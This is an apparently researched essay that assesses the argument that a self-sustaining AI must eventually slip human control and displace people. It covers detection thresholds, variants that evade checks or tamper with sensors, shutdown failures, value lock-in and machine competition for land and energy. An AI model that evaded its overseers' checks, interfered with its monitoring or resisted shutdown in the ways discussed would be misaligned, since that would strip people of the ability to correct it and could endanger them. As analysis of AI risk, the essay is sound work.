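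A variant that escapes the checks is not necessarily harmful, however. The reasoning shows only that selection favours uncorrected effects that help parts to spread. This is weaker than Ellen's conclusion that "evolution selects for the uncorrectable human-lethal effects", because killing people is not an advantage in itself. If 1,000 variants would spread unchecked and 100 of them would harm people, checks for harm to people that caught 99 of the harmful variants and none of the harmless ones would cut the harmful share from 10 percent to about 0.1 percent. The argument's advocates worry about the one harmful variant that remains, because one might be enough.

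That variant would also have to do enormous damage without the controller noticing. A controller that found nothing wrong in a variant's code might still notice that rivers were becoming poisonous wherever factories used it. Once the controller traced the damage to the variant, it could start replacing the affected parts, and *c* would no longer be zero. The main danger therefore comes from variants whose harm becomes visible only after it is irreversible, or that interfere with the sensors that would reveal it. Such variants are possible, but they are a much smaller group than the variants that escape inspection.

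### Cancer and Peto's paradox

Every large animal has to police its own cells, and cancer develops when this fails. An experiment published in 2001 by Vijay Shankaran, Robert Schreiber and colleagues provides some of the best evidence that policing favours variants that escape detection. They gave a cancer-causing chemical to normal mice and to mice without a working immune system, then transplanted the resulting tumours into healthy mice. The healthy mice rejected about 40 percent of the tumours from the mice without working immune systems, but none of those from the normal mice. The immune system in the normal mice had apparently destroyed the tumour cells it could recognise, leaving behind cells that escaped recognition.

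Cancer rates in large animals suggest that a body's policing of its cells does not always fail as the body grows. In 1977 the epidemiologist Richard Peto pointed out that a person has about 1,000 times as many cells as a mouse and lives about 30 times as long, yet does not have a correspondingly higher risk of cancer. This is called Peto's paradox. Elephants also get less cancer than their size would suggest. They have about 20 copies of a gene that makes damaged cells stop dividing or die, whereas people have one. In 2025 George Butler and colleagues compared 263 species and found that larger ones have more tumours, but the increase is far less than proportional to the number of cells.

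Taller people have a higher risk of cancer than shorter people with much the same defences, by roughly 10 percent for every 10 centimetres of height. So growth makes policing harder unless the defences also improve, as they have in elephants. This counts against the claim in step 5 that the control required must always exceed the control available, at least for policing parts. A system can become much larger and still keep its parts in check if it devotes more resources to checking them.

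Advocates can object that elephants evolved these defences through selection among whole animals, since those that died young of cancer left fewer calves. An AI without rivals would have no such history and would have to work out the right defences in advance. An elephant also has to suppress cancer for only a few decades. Each calf begins as a single cell, so most of the rogue cell lines in a parent's body die with the parent.

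An AI that ran for centuries without a break would lose this protection, but its designers could restore it by rebuilding each factory from a stored master design every few years and discarding everything the old factory had built for itself. Variants would then have only a few years to spread, although the system would have to decide which of its new knowledge to carry over.

### Stacking up independent checks

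One of Petillo's critics proposed that the AI could build 100 layers of defence. If evolution disabled one, the other 99 would report the fault, and the AI would replace it. The critic argued that a variant would have to get past all 100 at once, which is not how evolution usually works.

Whether a variant can get past the layers one at a time depends on how strong each layer is. Suppose there are ten independent checks that each catch 5 percent of a variant's copies in every cycle, and the variant has a 3 percent advantage. Even if it evades nine checks, it dies out, because the tenth still catches 5 percent of its copies, which is above the 2.9 percent threshold. But if each check catches only 1 percent, a variant that evades eight will spread, and its descendants can then evolve ways around the last two.

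Bacteria behave similarly. In 2016 Michael Baym, Roy Kishony and colleagues let bacteria spread across a large dish divided into strips, each containing ten times as much antibiotic as the one before. Within two weeks, the bacteria were growing in a strip with 1,000 times the dose of the first. They could not spread directly from a strip with no antibiotic into one with a very high dose.

Doctors prevent resistance in tuberculosis by giving several drugs at once. If one bacterium in a million resists the first drug and one in 100 million resists the second, only about one in 100 trillion will resist both by chance, and a patient carries far fewer bacteria than that. Strains that resist several drugs have evolved anyway, largely because many patients took only one effective drug at a time or stopped treatment early. By the same reasoning, an AI would be safer with a few strong, independent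 checks than with many weak ones, although a mistake shared by all the checks would defeat them no matter how many there were.

The same critic suggested dividing the AI into 100 minds that have to agree before it acts. Only one of them would learn from each new experience, and if it proposed something monstrous, the other 99 would delete and replace it. This would catch an obvious change of goals. But when a plan depends on new knowledge, the other 99 cannot easily tell a good plan from a bad one, so they have to either reject useful plans or trust the mind that proposed them.

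The AI could test its defences by running 10,000 simulations of 100,000 years each, and the critic thought it would be a good sign if none came close to a breach. If the runs were independent, finding no breaches would suggest a risk below about 3 in 10,000 per run. But that estimate would apply to the simulated world, and any physical effect the simulation left out would be missing from all 10,000 runs.

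### What *Toxoplasma* shows about hidden variants

Ellen's favourite example of a variant that escapes control is *Toxoplasma*, the parasite that makes rats approach cats. The rat is far more capable than the parasite but does nothing to stop it. People are more capable still, yet Ellen notes that about 30 percent of them carry the parasite and attributes more frequent accidents and lost friendships to it.

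The evidence for those effects is weak. When Karen Sugden and colleagues compared infected and uninfected New Zealanders in 2016, they found little sign of any difference in personality or behaviour. *Toxoplasma* has spread to more than two billion people, most of whom don't know they carry it, and it seldom makes them ill. It shows that a parasite can spread very widely undetected without seriously harming most of its hosts.

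A rat also cannot examine its own brain. People can detect the parasite with a blood test, and they eradicated smallpox, a far deadlier infection, once they understood how it spread and had a vaccine. So intelligence does protect against simpler things that copy themselves, but only after somebody notices the problem and decides it is worth solving.

### Whether selection would remove the controls themselves

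Ellen accepts that a variant inside an AI need not be a parasite, but argues that in evolutionary terms the parasites are the humans who restrain the machines for their own benefit. Human bodies have immune systems and barriers that keep viruses out of the reproductive organs because people with these defences had more surviving children. Controls that protect people would give machines no comparable benefit, and Ellen likens them to a faulty immune system that kills healthy gut bacteria. Ellen therefore predicts that selection will remove these controls.

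The prediction is plausible if several self-sustaining AIs are competing, because one that spends resources on protecting people will grow more slowly than one that doesn't. Inside a single system, the prediction requires that parts which drop the controls leave more copies than parts which keep them. Suppose that following the rules costs each part a fraction *k* of its output. A part that cheats saves this cost, but the system catches and removes a fraction *c* of the cheats in each cycle. Cheats then spread only if

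*c* < *k*.

If following the rules puts a part at a 3 percent disadvantage, the system has to catch just over 3 percent of the cheats in each cycle. Ellen's prediction is about barriers that people impose from outside, against the interests of the whole system. Controls that the system itself enforces can be burdensome and still last, because parts lose more by cheating than by complying.

Honeybee workers police one another's reproduction. They cannot mate, but they can lay unfertilised eggs that develop into males. Other workers eat nearly all of these eggs, so only about one male in a thousand is a worker's son. The policing persists because it helps the workers that do it pass on their genes, since they are usually more closely related to the queen's sons than to other workers' sons. The parts of an AI would get no such benefit from enforcing a rule that helps only people.

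Enforcement also uses resources, so an inspecting machine that skipped its inspections would have some to spare. Skipping would spread only if inspectors could use those spare resources to have more machines like themselves built. If a central plan fixes the number and design of inspectors, one that skips inspections leaves no more copies than one that does them.

As with the secretion genes in Aevol, a control is more likely to last if the machines need it too. For example, a program that finds parts multiplying out of control protects the factories as well as people. Rules that only help people, such as a limit on how much a factory may heat a river, would be less likely to last. Ellen's prediction is strongest for these rules, and weakest where the AI aims to keep them and can find the parts that break them using few resources.

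### What a proof of impossibility would have to show

All this policing depends on the AI keeping the goal of doing it. In a 2006 passage that Ellen quotes, Yudkowsky wrote that showing an AI cannot keep its goals would require proving one of two things. One is that the AI cannot copy or modify itself many times while keeping its way of making decisions knowably stable, with a low total chance of failure. The other is that it cannot keep its decisions tied to the consequences its programmers wanted, as its changing model of the world represents them.

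Exact copying and proofs about successor programs make the first alternative hard to establish. The second is more promising for the advocates. Suppose programmers tell an AI to keep people healthy and define health by hospital records. Decades later, the AI closes the hospitals because it can treat everybody at home, and it has to work out what the instruction now means. It may get this right because it understands what the programmers had in mind, but preserving the original instruction does not guarantee that it will.

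Both alternatives concern what the AI decides and what it expects to happen. Landry and Ellen worry at least as much about side effects that the AI's model leaves out, so a system could pass Yudkowsky's test and still not be safe in Ellen's sense.

### Singletons and locked-in values

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the idea of a singleton partly as a defence against evolution. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), he worried that competition might gradually eliminate everything people value, for instance if beings that only worked outcompeted beings that also enjoyed themselves. He argued that under some conditions the only remedy would be a globally coordinated policy that changed which kinds of being had the advantage. A singleton could do this with taxes and subsidies as well as by force. In the earlier formula, a tax lowers *s* and policing raises *c*.

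A singleton faces no pressure from rival systems, and Ellen's prediction about controls is most convincing where that pressure exists. The singleton's own parts still differ from one another, however. Bostrom's remedy is meant to regulate competition among those parts, but it works only if the singleton can recognise what it ought to tax.

*AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, concludes that advanced AI would make it technically feasible to preserve detailed values without loss and to build institutions that competently pursued them for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. Such an institution would store a full record of its values, possibly including complete digital minds, and protect it with error-correcting codes. When a new question arose, it could run a fresh copy of a stored mind and ask what to do. It would also need enough power to prevent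 anyone from overthrowing it.

Running fresh copies of a saved mind is a good defence against drift, for the same reason that starting each animal from a single cell is a good defence against cancer. Any changes to a copy disappear when the institution deletes it. But a mind restored after 300 years doesn't know what has happened since it was saved, so other systems have to brief it on the world it must judge, and those systems may have changed. An institution could reduce this problem by having several independent systems prepare the briefing and letting the restored mind question them.

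Before that report appeared, the best-known claims about lock-in had little detailed support. Holden Karnofsky's *Weak point in “most important century”*, on Cold Takes, named lock-in as one of the weakest parts of the case that this century could be the most important in history, and called the original discussion "pretty hand-wavy". Economist Robin Hanson's *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, on Overcoming Bias, doubted that one AI would suddenly outgrow all others, and added that even a power that dominated Earth would meet alien competitors in roughly a billion years. These doubts matter less here because the advocates of substrate-needs convergence are concerned with about 500 years, and an institution could last longer than that without lasting anywhere near a billion.

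*AGI and Lock-in* describes ways to keep values stable without having to predict all the effects of a machine economy. Anyone who thinks goal drift is inevitable has to explain why those methods would fail. The paper does not refute step 5, however, because it assumes that the AI systems will be competent to pursue the values they preserve, which the advocates deny.

### Ellen's claim that learning is more basic than goals

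Ellen's explanation starts from the definition of a self-sustaining AI, which requires the AI to keep learning but not to keep a stable goal. People who work on alignment often start with the goal and ask how the AI will pursue it. *Lenses of Control* calls the AI they assume a "persistent super-optimizer", meaning that its starting values are a good guide to how the world will end up. They expect the world to settle into the state the AI aims for, which Petillo compares to a ball settling at the bottom of a bowl. In Petillo's account, substrate-needs convergence is the claim that evolution creates a second, deeper bowl.

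Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. Ellen replies that an AI might start with any goal but could not keep every goal equally well. An AI whose goal leads to its own destruction, for example, will not keep that goal for long. More generally, Ellen argues that the code representing a goal has to persist alongside other code that is also changing and spreading, or the goal disappears. Over time, the AI would move toward whatever maintains and increases its hardware.

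The example about self-destruction is correct, but the general conclusion does not follow from it. Many goals are compatible with survival, including the goal of looking after people, which gives an AI a good reason to keep itself running. Selection would remove such a goal only if parts without it left more copies, so the argument again depends on the balance between *c* and *s*. A commenter on *Deconfusing ‘AI’ and ‘evolution’* thought Ellen's reasoning might prove too much, because it seems to imply that no mind could have a lasting preference for anything except survival.

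A goal is safest when the beings that hold it can also limit the spread of those that don't, as human birth rates illustrate. A critic of Petillo pointed out that selection favours reproduction, yet people in the 21st century are having fewer children than their grandparents did. So intelligent beings can follow goals that conflict with selection, at least for a few generations. But nobody prevents groups with larger families from growing faster than the rest, and if their children keep the same habits, those groups will become a larger share of the population.

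Learning can also change an AI's behaviour without changing its goals. A doctor who stops prescribing a drug after reading about its side effects still wants patients to recover. The commenter who raised the worry about survival was unsure what separates a drift in values from the same principles adapting to new knowledge. The difference would be easy to see if an AI's goals were stored in a separate file, but in a neural network the same parameters can affect both knowledge and goals, so training that improves the system's knowledge may also alter its goals. This is a better reason to worry about learning than the claim that learning is more basic than goals, and it would apply even if selection had no effect.

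### An AI that saw the danger coming

If substrate-needs convergence is true, a superintelligence should be able to work that out, and one that cared about people might decide not to continue existing. A commenter on *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* compared such a superintelligence to a villager who loves his neighbours, is bitten by a werewolf, and learns that he will kill them all at the next full moon. With no cure and nobody strong enough to stop him, he would kill himself first. Another commenter added that a more capable villager would also make sure no werewolf could bite anyone again.

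Landry objected that the story assumes what it needs to show, since the villager cares from the start and keeps caring until he acts. An AI that found it could never stay safe for people might decide the goal was unattainable and turn to its other goals, such as building better successors. The commenter replied that the post asks what happens if alignment succeeds, so it is fair to assume that it has. The reply is right, because people who care about someone don't stop caring when they learn that they endanger that person, and an AI that would stop was poorly aligned from the start.

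Petillo's more useful answer is that timing matters. An AI still inside a laboratory could shut down easily, and might only have to persuade its makers not to build another. It might be too late for an AI that already ran much of the world and whose parts had begun to drift. Trying to shut everything down would favour the parts that were hardest to shut down. Ellen adds that drift might have changed the AI's controls, and so its willingness to stop, before it recognised the danger.

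Suppose a shutdown order stops 99.9 percent of a billion machines. The million still running could rebuild if they included mines, chip factories and everything in between, and their successors might inherit whatever kept them from shutting down. A million scattered robots with no source of spare parts would wear out. The strict dependence between parts that Ellen describes would therefore make a shutdown easier to complete.

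A commenter on *Deconfusing ‘AI’ and ‘evolution’* suggested that an aligned AI could set a date for its own destruction and leave people with the means to create a fresh version. Like rebuilding from a master design, this would limit how long variants had to spread. Most human cells have a similar timer. The caps on their chromosomes shorten with each division, and the cells stop dividing after about 50 divisions. This prevents many cancers, but roughly 85 to 90 percent of cancers switch on an enzyme that rebuilds the caps. A timer inside every machine could be evaded in a similar way, because a machine that kept running past its date would go on copying itself after the others stopped. It would be safer for people to hold something the machines needed and could not make.

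An aligned AI could avoid becoming self-sustaining by refusing to automate certain jobs that it could do, and the argument would then not apply to it. Petillo again replies that somebody else could build an AI without this restriction. To prevent that, the aligned AI might have to operate across the whole world, and Petillo points out that an AI deployed on that scale would have much more trouble shutting itself down.

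## Whether machine needs are incompatible with human life

Even if all this policing fails and the parts of a self-sustaining AI drift toward whatever helps them persist and multiply, people are in danger only if those same things harm people. Steps 7 to 9 of Petillo's chain make that connection, and critics have discussed them much less than step 5. In *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, Petillo calls step 7, the incompatibility of machine and biological needs, "non-controversial". Petillo also considers the plausibility of step 8, the competitive advantage of machines, non-controversial, but not its likelihood.

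These steps combine three claims. Machines may need lethal conditions in some places, such as inside a furnace. They may gain by spreading those conditions over the whole planet. The spread may continue unchecked until people have nowhere left to live. The advocates' examples support only the first claim.

### What chips and bodies need

Ellen's main example in *The Control Problem* is temperature. Chipmakers have to heat silicon above 1,400 °C to melt it. (Ellen gives this figure for silicon dioxide, but it is the melting point of pure silicon.) Ellen adds that computation runs best at extremely low temperatures, which reduce the wires' resistance. A human body would burn in the furnace, and below 0 °C ice crystals would destroy its cells. Chipmaking also uses poisons such as arsine, a gas that can kill within half an hour at 50 parts per million.

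| Condition | Making chips | Running chips | Human body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | Over 1,400 °C in the crystal furnace, about 21 °C in the cleanroom | Usually 0 to 70 °C around an ordinary chip | About 37 °C inside |
| Oxygen | Unwanted in many of the tools | Unnecessary, and it helps to corrode metal | Essential at every moment |
| Water | Large amounts, extremely pure | Useful for cooling, harmful on bare circuits | Two or three litres a day |
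| Poisons | Arsine, hydrofluoric acid and others | None | Traces can do harm |

Today's hardware poorly fits Ellen's description of machine and human needs as having "mostly non-overlap". Chipmaking cleanrooms have to stay close to room temperature, because even slight warming distorts the circuit patterns. Data centres usually supply their computers with air at 18 to 27 °C, which is also comfortable for people.

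The lethal conditions exist inside sealed equipment, and people can live nearby. Some of the world's most advanced chip plants, for example, operate in Hsinchu, a Taiwanese city of about 450,000 people. In a footnote to *Deconfusing ‘AI’ and ‘evolution’*, Ellen partly concedes this by listing mines, silicon refineries, cleanrooms and supercooled server racks as contained places that may already suit machines.

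Containment does sometimes fail. In 1981 officials in San Jose, California, learned that solvents from a leaking tank at a Fairchild Semiconductor plant had reached a well that supplied drinking water. The company closed the plant, and the clean-up took years. But the leak came from a badly built tank and did not help make the chips. With a better tank, the plant would have made the same chips without contaminating anyone's drinking water.

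### Whether machines would gain by changing the whole planet

Ellen argues that conditions on Earth are much further from what machines need than from what people need, and calls this difference the "terraforming gap". People make small changes to their surroundings because evolution has already fitted them to the planet, whereas machines would make large ones.

This is hard to reconcile with Ellen's claim in *Evolution is dumb and slow right* that the hard parts of a self-sustaining AI are stable under most temperatures and pressures now found on the Earth's surface. If so, they would gain little from a different climate. Tolerance does make machines more dangerous in another way, because they could keep working while conditions became deadly for people, but it does not explain why they would cause those conditions.

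Oxygen is a good test case because machines do not breathe it and it corrodes them. Halving the amount in the air by letting iron rust would take about 1.4 million billion tonnes of iron, which is more than 700,000 years of steel production at today's rate. An industry 1,000 times larger would still need about seven centuries. Filling a cabinet with nitrogen protects the electronics inside at almost no cost, and only the machines in that cabinet benefit. Removing oxygen from the whole atmosphere, like drying the air over a continent, would help rival variants just as much.

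Ellen also makes a statistical argument. Machines would need different combinations of atoms from living things, and larger energy changes to assemble their hard parts, so most of the combinations their evolution could reach would kill people. That is probably true, but evolution does not search at random. It starts from machines that already work in ordinary air, and most of the lethal combinations would also be useless to the machines.

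The advocates have a stronger case if they drop the idea that machines would benefit from the harm. Chipmakers and many other industries use PFAS, a family of chemicals that hardly break down. In 2022 Ian Cousins and colleagues reported that levels of one of these chemicals in rain often exceeded the American health advisory for drinking water, even in Antarctica and on the Tibetan plateau. Companies gained by using the chemicals and saved money by not capturing them, but nobody gained from the contamination of Antarctica itself. Selection could act on a self-sustaining AI in the same way, by favouring factories that don't spend resources on filtering their waste. The result might or might not be lethal, depending on which wastes the factories happened to produce, whereas step 9 requires it to be lethal.

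### Landry's claim about metabolism

Landry gives a more general reason to expect conflict. Anything that acts must take energy from its surroundings, and an aligned AI would have to use that energy in ways that still let people get theirs. Landry infers that two kinds of being can stay aligned only to the extent that they share a metabolism, and that their alignment will weaken over time where their metabolisms differ. A metabolism here is a way of obtaining energy and materials and turning them into working parts. Landry expects the mismatch to persist whatever hardware future AI uses, because anything artificial would draw on a wider range of elements and energy sources than life does.

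Living things provide many counterexamples. Peas and beans house bacteria in their roots. The bacteria turn nitrogen from the air into a form the plant can use, and the plant feeds them sugar. The partnership works because each can do chemistry that the other can't. People, by contrast, share nearly the same metabolism and have fought one another over food and land throughout history.

Landry could reply that peas and bacteria still use the same basic molecules, so each can live on what the other produces, whereas machines would have no use for anything people produce. But that reply makes exchange the important condition instead of similarity, and Landry's principle becomes the economic argument of *No People as Pets* that machines will not support people who have nothing to offer. Exchange is one way for two kinds of being to coexist. An AI that valued people for their own sake would not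 need anything in return, and whether it could keep that value is again a question of whether AI can be controlled.

### Competing for the same resources

Ecologists have studied when one species displaces another. In the 1930s the Russian biologist Georgii Gause grew two species of *Paramecium*, a single-celled animal, in the same tubes with the same food. Each did well alone, but together one always died out. Gause then paired the species that had died out, which ate bacteria floating higher in the tube, with a third species that fed mainly on yeast at the bottom, and both survived.

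The principle of competitive exclusion generalises this result. Two species cannot coexist indefinitely in a stable environment if the same resource limits both of them and one uses it better. This principle is a problem for step 7, because the more machines' needs differ from ours, the less machines compete with us.

A simple version of the standard competition equations, which Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra developed in the 1920s, shows what matters:

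*H* = *K* − *aM*

The number of people who can live alongside *M* machines is *H* = *K* − *aM*, where *K* is the number who could live if there were no machines and *a* is the number each machine displaces by using what they need. Suppose *K* is 10 billion and *a* is 0.1. Fifty billion machines would leave room for five billion people, and 100 billion would leave room for none. If *a* were zero, no number of machines would displace anyone. So the outcome depends on how much machines take from people and on what eventually limits the number of machines.

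The machines would not need much from human bodies, and our land would be far more useful to them. *Deconfusing ‘AI’ and ‘evolution’* describes people as useless workers but useful "prey", whose atoms and energy evolution would redirect to the machines. But a body is mostly water and carbon compounds, with hardly any silicon, and the energy in all living human bodies would run the world economy for only two or three days.

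A self-sustaining AI on Earth would probably get much of its power from sunlight, so its demand for energy would also be a demand for land. The world now uses energy at a rate of about 20 trillion watts. Solar farms average roughly 10 watts per square metre over day and night, so they could supply all of it from 2 million square kilometres, a little over 1 percent of the Earth's land. Solar farms covering the Sahara could supply more than four times as much. But a machine economy that used 50 times today's energy would need about two-thirds of all land, and farming now uses about a third.

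Step 8 looks strong here. Crops usually store less than 1 percent of the sunlight that falls on them, while solar panels turn about 20 percent of it into electricity. In *The Control Problem*, Ellen adds that electric motors outperform muscles, that software copies itself faster than people can teach one another, and that chips need no oxygen. Ellen also grants that brains process information with much less energy than current chips, and that machines cost more to start up, though people are now paying that cost. Another advantage of living things is that a seed can build a whole plant from air, water and soil. But machines could win a contest over land without being better at everything.

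Water is a smaller problem than heat. A large chip plant can use tens of millions of litres of fresh water a day, which matters in a drought, but it could desalinate seawater with a small fraction of the electricity it already uses. Heat is harder to avoid because nearly all the energy machines use becomes heat, and the planet can release only so much without warming.

These contests support the argument better than furnaces and poisons do, but the danger they pose depends on the AI's growth. A self-sustaining AI that stayed the size of today's economy could leave people nearly all the land, even if its needs were completely different from theirs.

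### The last pockets

In *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, Petillo considers the objection that machines might stop before taking everything, because the last pockets of life would be worth little to them and take resources to destroy. Petillo dismisses this as "grasping at straws" and argues that selection acts on every part of the AI all the time, so sceptics have to explain why any place would stay off limits indefinitely.

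The burden of proof is on defenders of step 9, the claim that an AI will destroy all biological life. They have to show that nothing would stop the AI's expansion. Constant selection does not show this, because house mice are also under constant selection and have not spread into the oceans.

The closest precedent for one chemistry displacing another is the rise of oxygen. Mitchell Porter, the commenter on *The Control Problem* who called the argument a plausible scenario, compares the spread of machines to the way oxygen-using life is thought to have wiped out most of an older ecosystem. About 2.4 billion years ago, microbes that released oxygen as waste began to change the air, and oxygen is poisonous to many organisms that evolved without it. Microbes leave few fossils, so nobody knows how many kinds disappeared. But anaerobes, which live without oxygen, still thrive in mud, deep rock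 and animals' intestines. Oxygen-using microbes at the surface of wet mud even shelter some of them by using up the oxygen before it reaches the layers below.

So displacement can stop far short of extinction, even when the newcomers gain nothing by stopping. Advocates of the argument can fairly reply that people are much harder to shelter than anaerobic microbes. A whole community of them can live in a spoonful of mud, while people need farmland, clean water and breathable air.

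In 1991 eight people sealed themselves inside Biosphere 2, a greenhouse complex of more than a hectare in Arizona, with their own farm and miniature ecosystems. Over 16 months the oxygen fell from about 21 to 14.5 percent because microbes in the rich soil used it faster than the plants replaced it, and staff outside had to pump more in. A human refuge on a ruined Earth would need similar help from outside. People in one valley could survive if every other valley were lost, but they could not survive a lasting change in the atmosphere, which all valleys share.

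### Space, symbiosis and sacred cows

Porter accepts that machines' physical needs create a real pressure, but doubts that it must outweigh every other pressure. Porter first objects that machines can use the rest of the solar system. The Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the sun's light, and space has no oxygen or rain to corrode metal.

Ellen compared this to expecting an invasive species in Australia to decide to leave for another island. A population of components makes no such decision, and parts that stayed near the Earth's existing mines and factories would multiply faster than parts that spent resources on leaving. Even if some left, others would remain. This is a good reply to the claim that empty space elsewhere is enough to protect the Earth, but it doesn't work against a singleton that controls where its factories build, unless step 5 is already true.

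Porter then asked why people can toilet-train a child but could not persuade a machine civilisation to stay off the Earth. Ellen answered that children depend on adults and suffer when they harm those around them, so evolution has prepared them to learn such rules. She added that an untrained child does only local damage. Porter replied that alignment research aims to give AI by design what evolution gave children, and that the differences Ellen listed show that this is hard, not that it is logically impossible.

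Symbiosis was another possibility, since separate forms of life have often come to depend on each other. Ellen replied, much as *No People as Pets* does, that people would have nothing to offer in return, so selection would not favour machines that kept them around. The machines would trade among themselves, and their economy would separate from ours. Ellen is probably right that people could not rely on mutual benefit. But some species benefit from others without helping or noticeably harming them, as swallows do when they nest in barns. People could live beside machines this way if they placed very little burden on them, or if the machines had some lasting reason to accept the burden.

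Porter also compared a machine culture of restraint to the Hindu refusal to eat cattle. Another commenter suggested an economic explanation for that refusal, which is that a family without enough land can still keep a cow if the cow may wander and graze on other people's land.

Ellen gave several reasons why the comparison fails. Hinduism is only about 4,000 years old, a short time in human evolution. Cows need almost the same surroundings as people, and they give their keepers milk. People who eat meat also stop growing at adult size, whereas machines could keep expanding. The point about age is weak, because 4,000 years of restraint is eight times as long as the period Ellen is worried about, though machines might evolve much faster than people. The point about milk is strong, because India's cows show that people can protect an animal they find useful, and machines would have no such use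 for us.

New Zealand's kākāpō, a flightless parrot with almost no economic value, is a better example for Porter. Only about 50 were left in the mid-1990s. There are now more than 200, because conservation workers look after the birds closely and keep predators off their islands. People do this because they want the kākāpō to survive, and it would probably die out within decades if they stopped. Human survival beside a self-sustaining AI might depend on the same kind of sustained care.

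Ellen's other objection, that virtually all the machines would have to show restraint, becomes true of harms that add up as the machines multiply. Suppose a river can safely dilute the waste of 1,000 careless factories. If there are 10,000 factories, 90 percent of them have to be careful, and if there are a million, 99.9 percent do. Unlimited growth therefore requires near-universal restraint, but an AI could avoid that requirement by limiting the number of factories on the river.

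### Hybrids, engineered organisms and mirror life

Petillo argues that combining people with machines would not resolve the conflict between their material needs, because a hybrid only moves that conflict inside one individual. Petillo is right that hybrids offer no automatic escape, but the conflict would mostly be outside the individual. A pacemaker can work inside a warm, salty human body for ten years because its sealed case keeps the two apart. The severe conditions occur in the factories that make its parts, and hybrids would still need those factories. A partnership in which people and AI could reproduce only together would change their incentives, but not the chemical conditions needed to make machine parts.

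In the comments on *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, Petillo asked about organisms engineered to do the work of advanced AI. Ellen answered that substrate-needs convergence would not apply to them, or would apply only to a limited extent. Ellen still worried about what they might do over the long term if people used them as slaves, and thought the original problem would return if the organisms managed to transfer their minds to machines.

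By the logic of competitive exclusion, though, engineered organisms might be the more direct rivals, because they would need the same food, water and farmland as people. Those shared needs would also make them less likely to poison the planet by accident.

Mirror life is harder to classify. Many biological molecules can take two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, and all known life builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed components. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has yet made, would use the opposite forms throughout. Ellen says in *Deconfusing ‘AI’ and ‘evolution’* that one could call such an organism artificial and apply much of the argument to it. Its metabolism would have to differ from ours, and it might be able to consume existing life while being inedible to it.

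In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria might escape many of the defences of people, animals and plants, as well as the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check, and recommended that nobody create them. Mirror bacteria would be dangerous because they could spread with little able to attack them, not because they needed different surroundings. They would live at the same temperatures as ordinary bacteria, in the same soil and water and perhaps in the same bodies. A self-sustaining AI could have the same one-sided advantage if people could no longer switch off or dismantle its machines, even if those machines all ran best at room temperature.

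## Whether a small risk of failure becomes certain, and how soon

Even if machines and people have conflicting needs, the conflict might take a very long time to kill anyone. Ellen's stronger conclusion, convergence, is that the chance of human extinction must approach certainty over time. In a footnote to *The Control Problem*, Ellen defines "long term" as infinite time in theory and decades to centuries in practice. But a chance that approaches certainty over infinite time could still be negligible after 500 years, so the advocates have to show both that failure must come and that it would come soon.

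A commenter on *Deconfusing ‘AI’ and ‘evolution’* similarly wrote that one could also call human extinction inevitable because of the second law of thermodynamics, but should then mention the timescale.

### The comparison with perpetual motion

Ellen compares keeping a self-sustaining AI safe to building a perpetual motion machine. Inventors hoped that a wheel, once pushed, would turn forever and do useful work without fuel. Every design stops because friction and the work use up the energy it started with. Ellen's "perpetual learning machine" would keep running, but it would gradually lose its potential to run as its makers intended, because it would keep changing in response to the world. Engineers could add controls to restore the intended behaviour, as inventors tried to feed a wheel's lost energy back into it, but Ellen expects the controls to fail too.

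At any moment the machine could change in many ways, each of which leads to further possible changes. Ellen suspects that only a tiny fraction of these paths are safe for people. Given enough time, the machine would leave the safe ones. A friend of Ellen's made the same argument about successive versions of an AI, each of which would have to be aligned in turn.

The perpetual learning machine is an idealisation, like the perfectly efficient heat engine that physicists use to work out the limits of real engines. Ellen does not think any machine would run forever.

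The comparison fails because a perpetual motion machine, by definition, gets no energy from outside, whereas a self-sustaining AI would run on sunlight or fuel. Under the second law of thermodynamics, the entropy of an isolated system, roughly its disorder, cannot decrease. But a system that takes in energy can stay ordered by releasing heat to its surroundings, as refrigerators and living things do. Microbes, for example, have been repairing and copying themselves for more than three billion years. John von Neumann developed his theory of self-reproduction to explain how organisms "locally beat the second law", according to Binghamton University's *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*.

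The theoretical minimum energy for correcting errors is tiny. In the earlier example, a system that keeps five copies of a trillion-bit program has to correct about five million flipped bits a day. Erasing that many bits takes at least about 10^−14 joules, roughly a ten-millionth of the kinetic energy of a flying mosquito. Real computers use far more than the minimum, but still very little compared with what a solar farm produces.

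Von Neumann's work gives the advocates some support, however. He considered self-copying trivial, since crystals do it, and wanted to find the level of complexity at which copying allows evolution. All the living things that have maintained themselves for billions of years have also evolved. Thermodynamics permits endless repair, but the repaired system may still change.

A bigger problem for the comparison is that safety has no equivalent of the conservation of energy. That law lets an engineer reject any perpetual motion machine without studying the design, because no arrangement of wheels can increase the total energy. Nobody has found a way to measure an AI's potential to run as intended, or shown that contact with the world can only reduce it. Ellen calls it a nitpick to object that no impossibility is 100 percent certain. That is fair for the conservation of energy, which has passed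 every test for well over a century, but step 5 has not been tested like that. In *The Control Problem*, Ellen also allows that controlling AI could turn out to be more like building a flying machine, which seemed impossible until people built one.

### How small risks add up

Suppose a self-sustaining AI has a 0.1 percent chance of causing human extinction each year. The chance that people survive for *T* years is then 0.999^*T*. The total risk is about 39 percent over 500 years and 63 percent over 1,000, and it keeps rising toward 100 percent, as it would with any constant yearly risk, however small.

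But the yearly risk may not be constant. If *h*₁ is the risk in the first year, *h*₂ the risk in the second year for people who survived the first, and so on, the chance of surviving *T* years is

(1 − *h*₁)(1 − *h*₂) … (1 − *h*ₜ).

As long as no single year is certain to be fatal, the long-run chance of survival depends on the sum of the yearly risks. The chance falls toward zero if that sum grows without limit, but stays above zero if the sum levels off.

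| Yearly risk | Total after 500 years | Total after 1,000 years | Total in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.1% | 39% | 63% | 100% |
| 0.1% in the first century, half that in the second, a third in the third, and so on | 20% | 25% | 100% |
| 0.1% in the first century, then halving every century | 18% | 18% | 18% |
| 0.001% at first, doubling every 50 years | 40% | 100% | 100% |

The second row meets Ellen's definition of convergence, but the total risk takes nearly 60,000 years to reach 50 percent and more than five billion trillion years to reach 99 percent, so convergence in this sense could be true and still have no practical importance.

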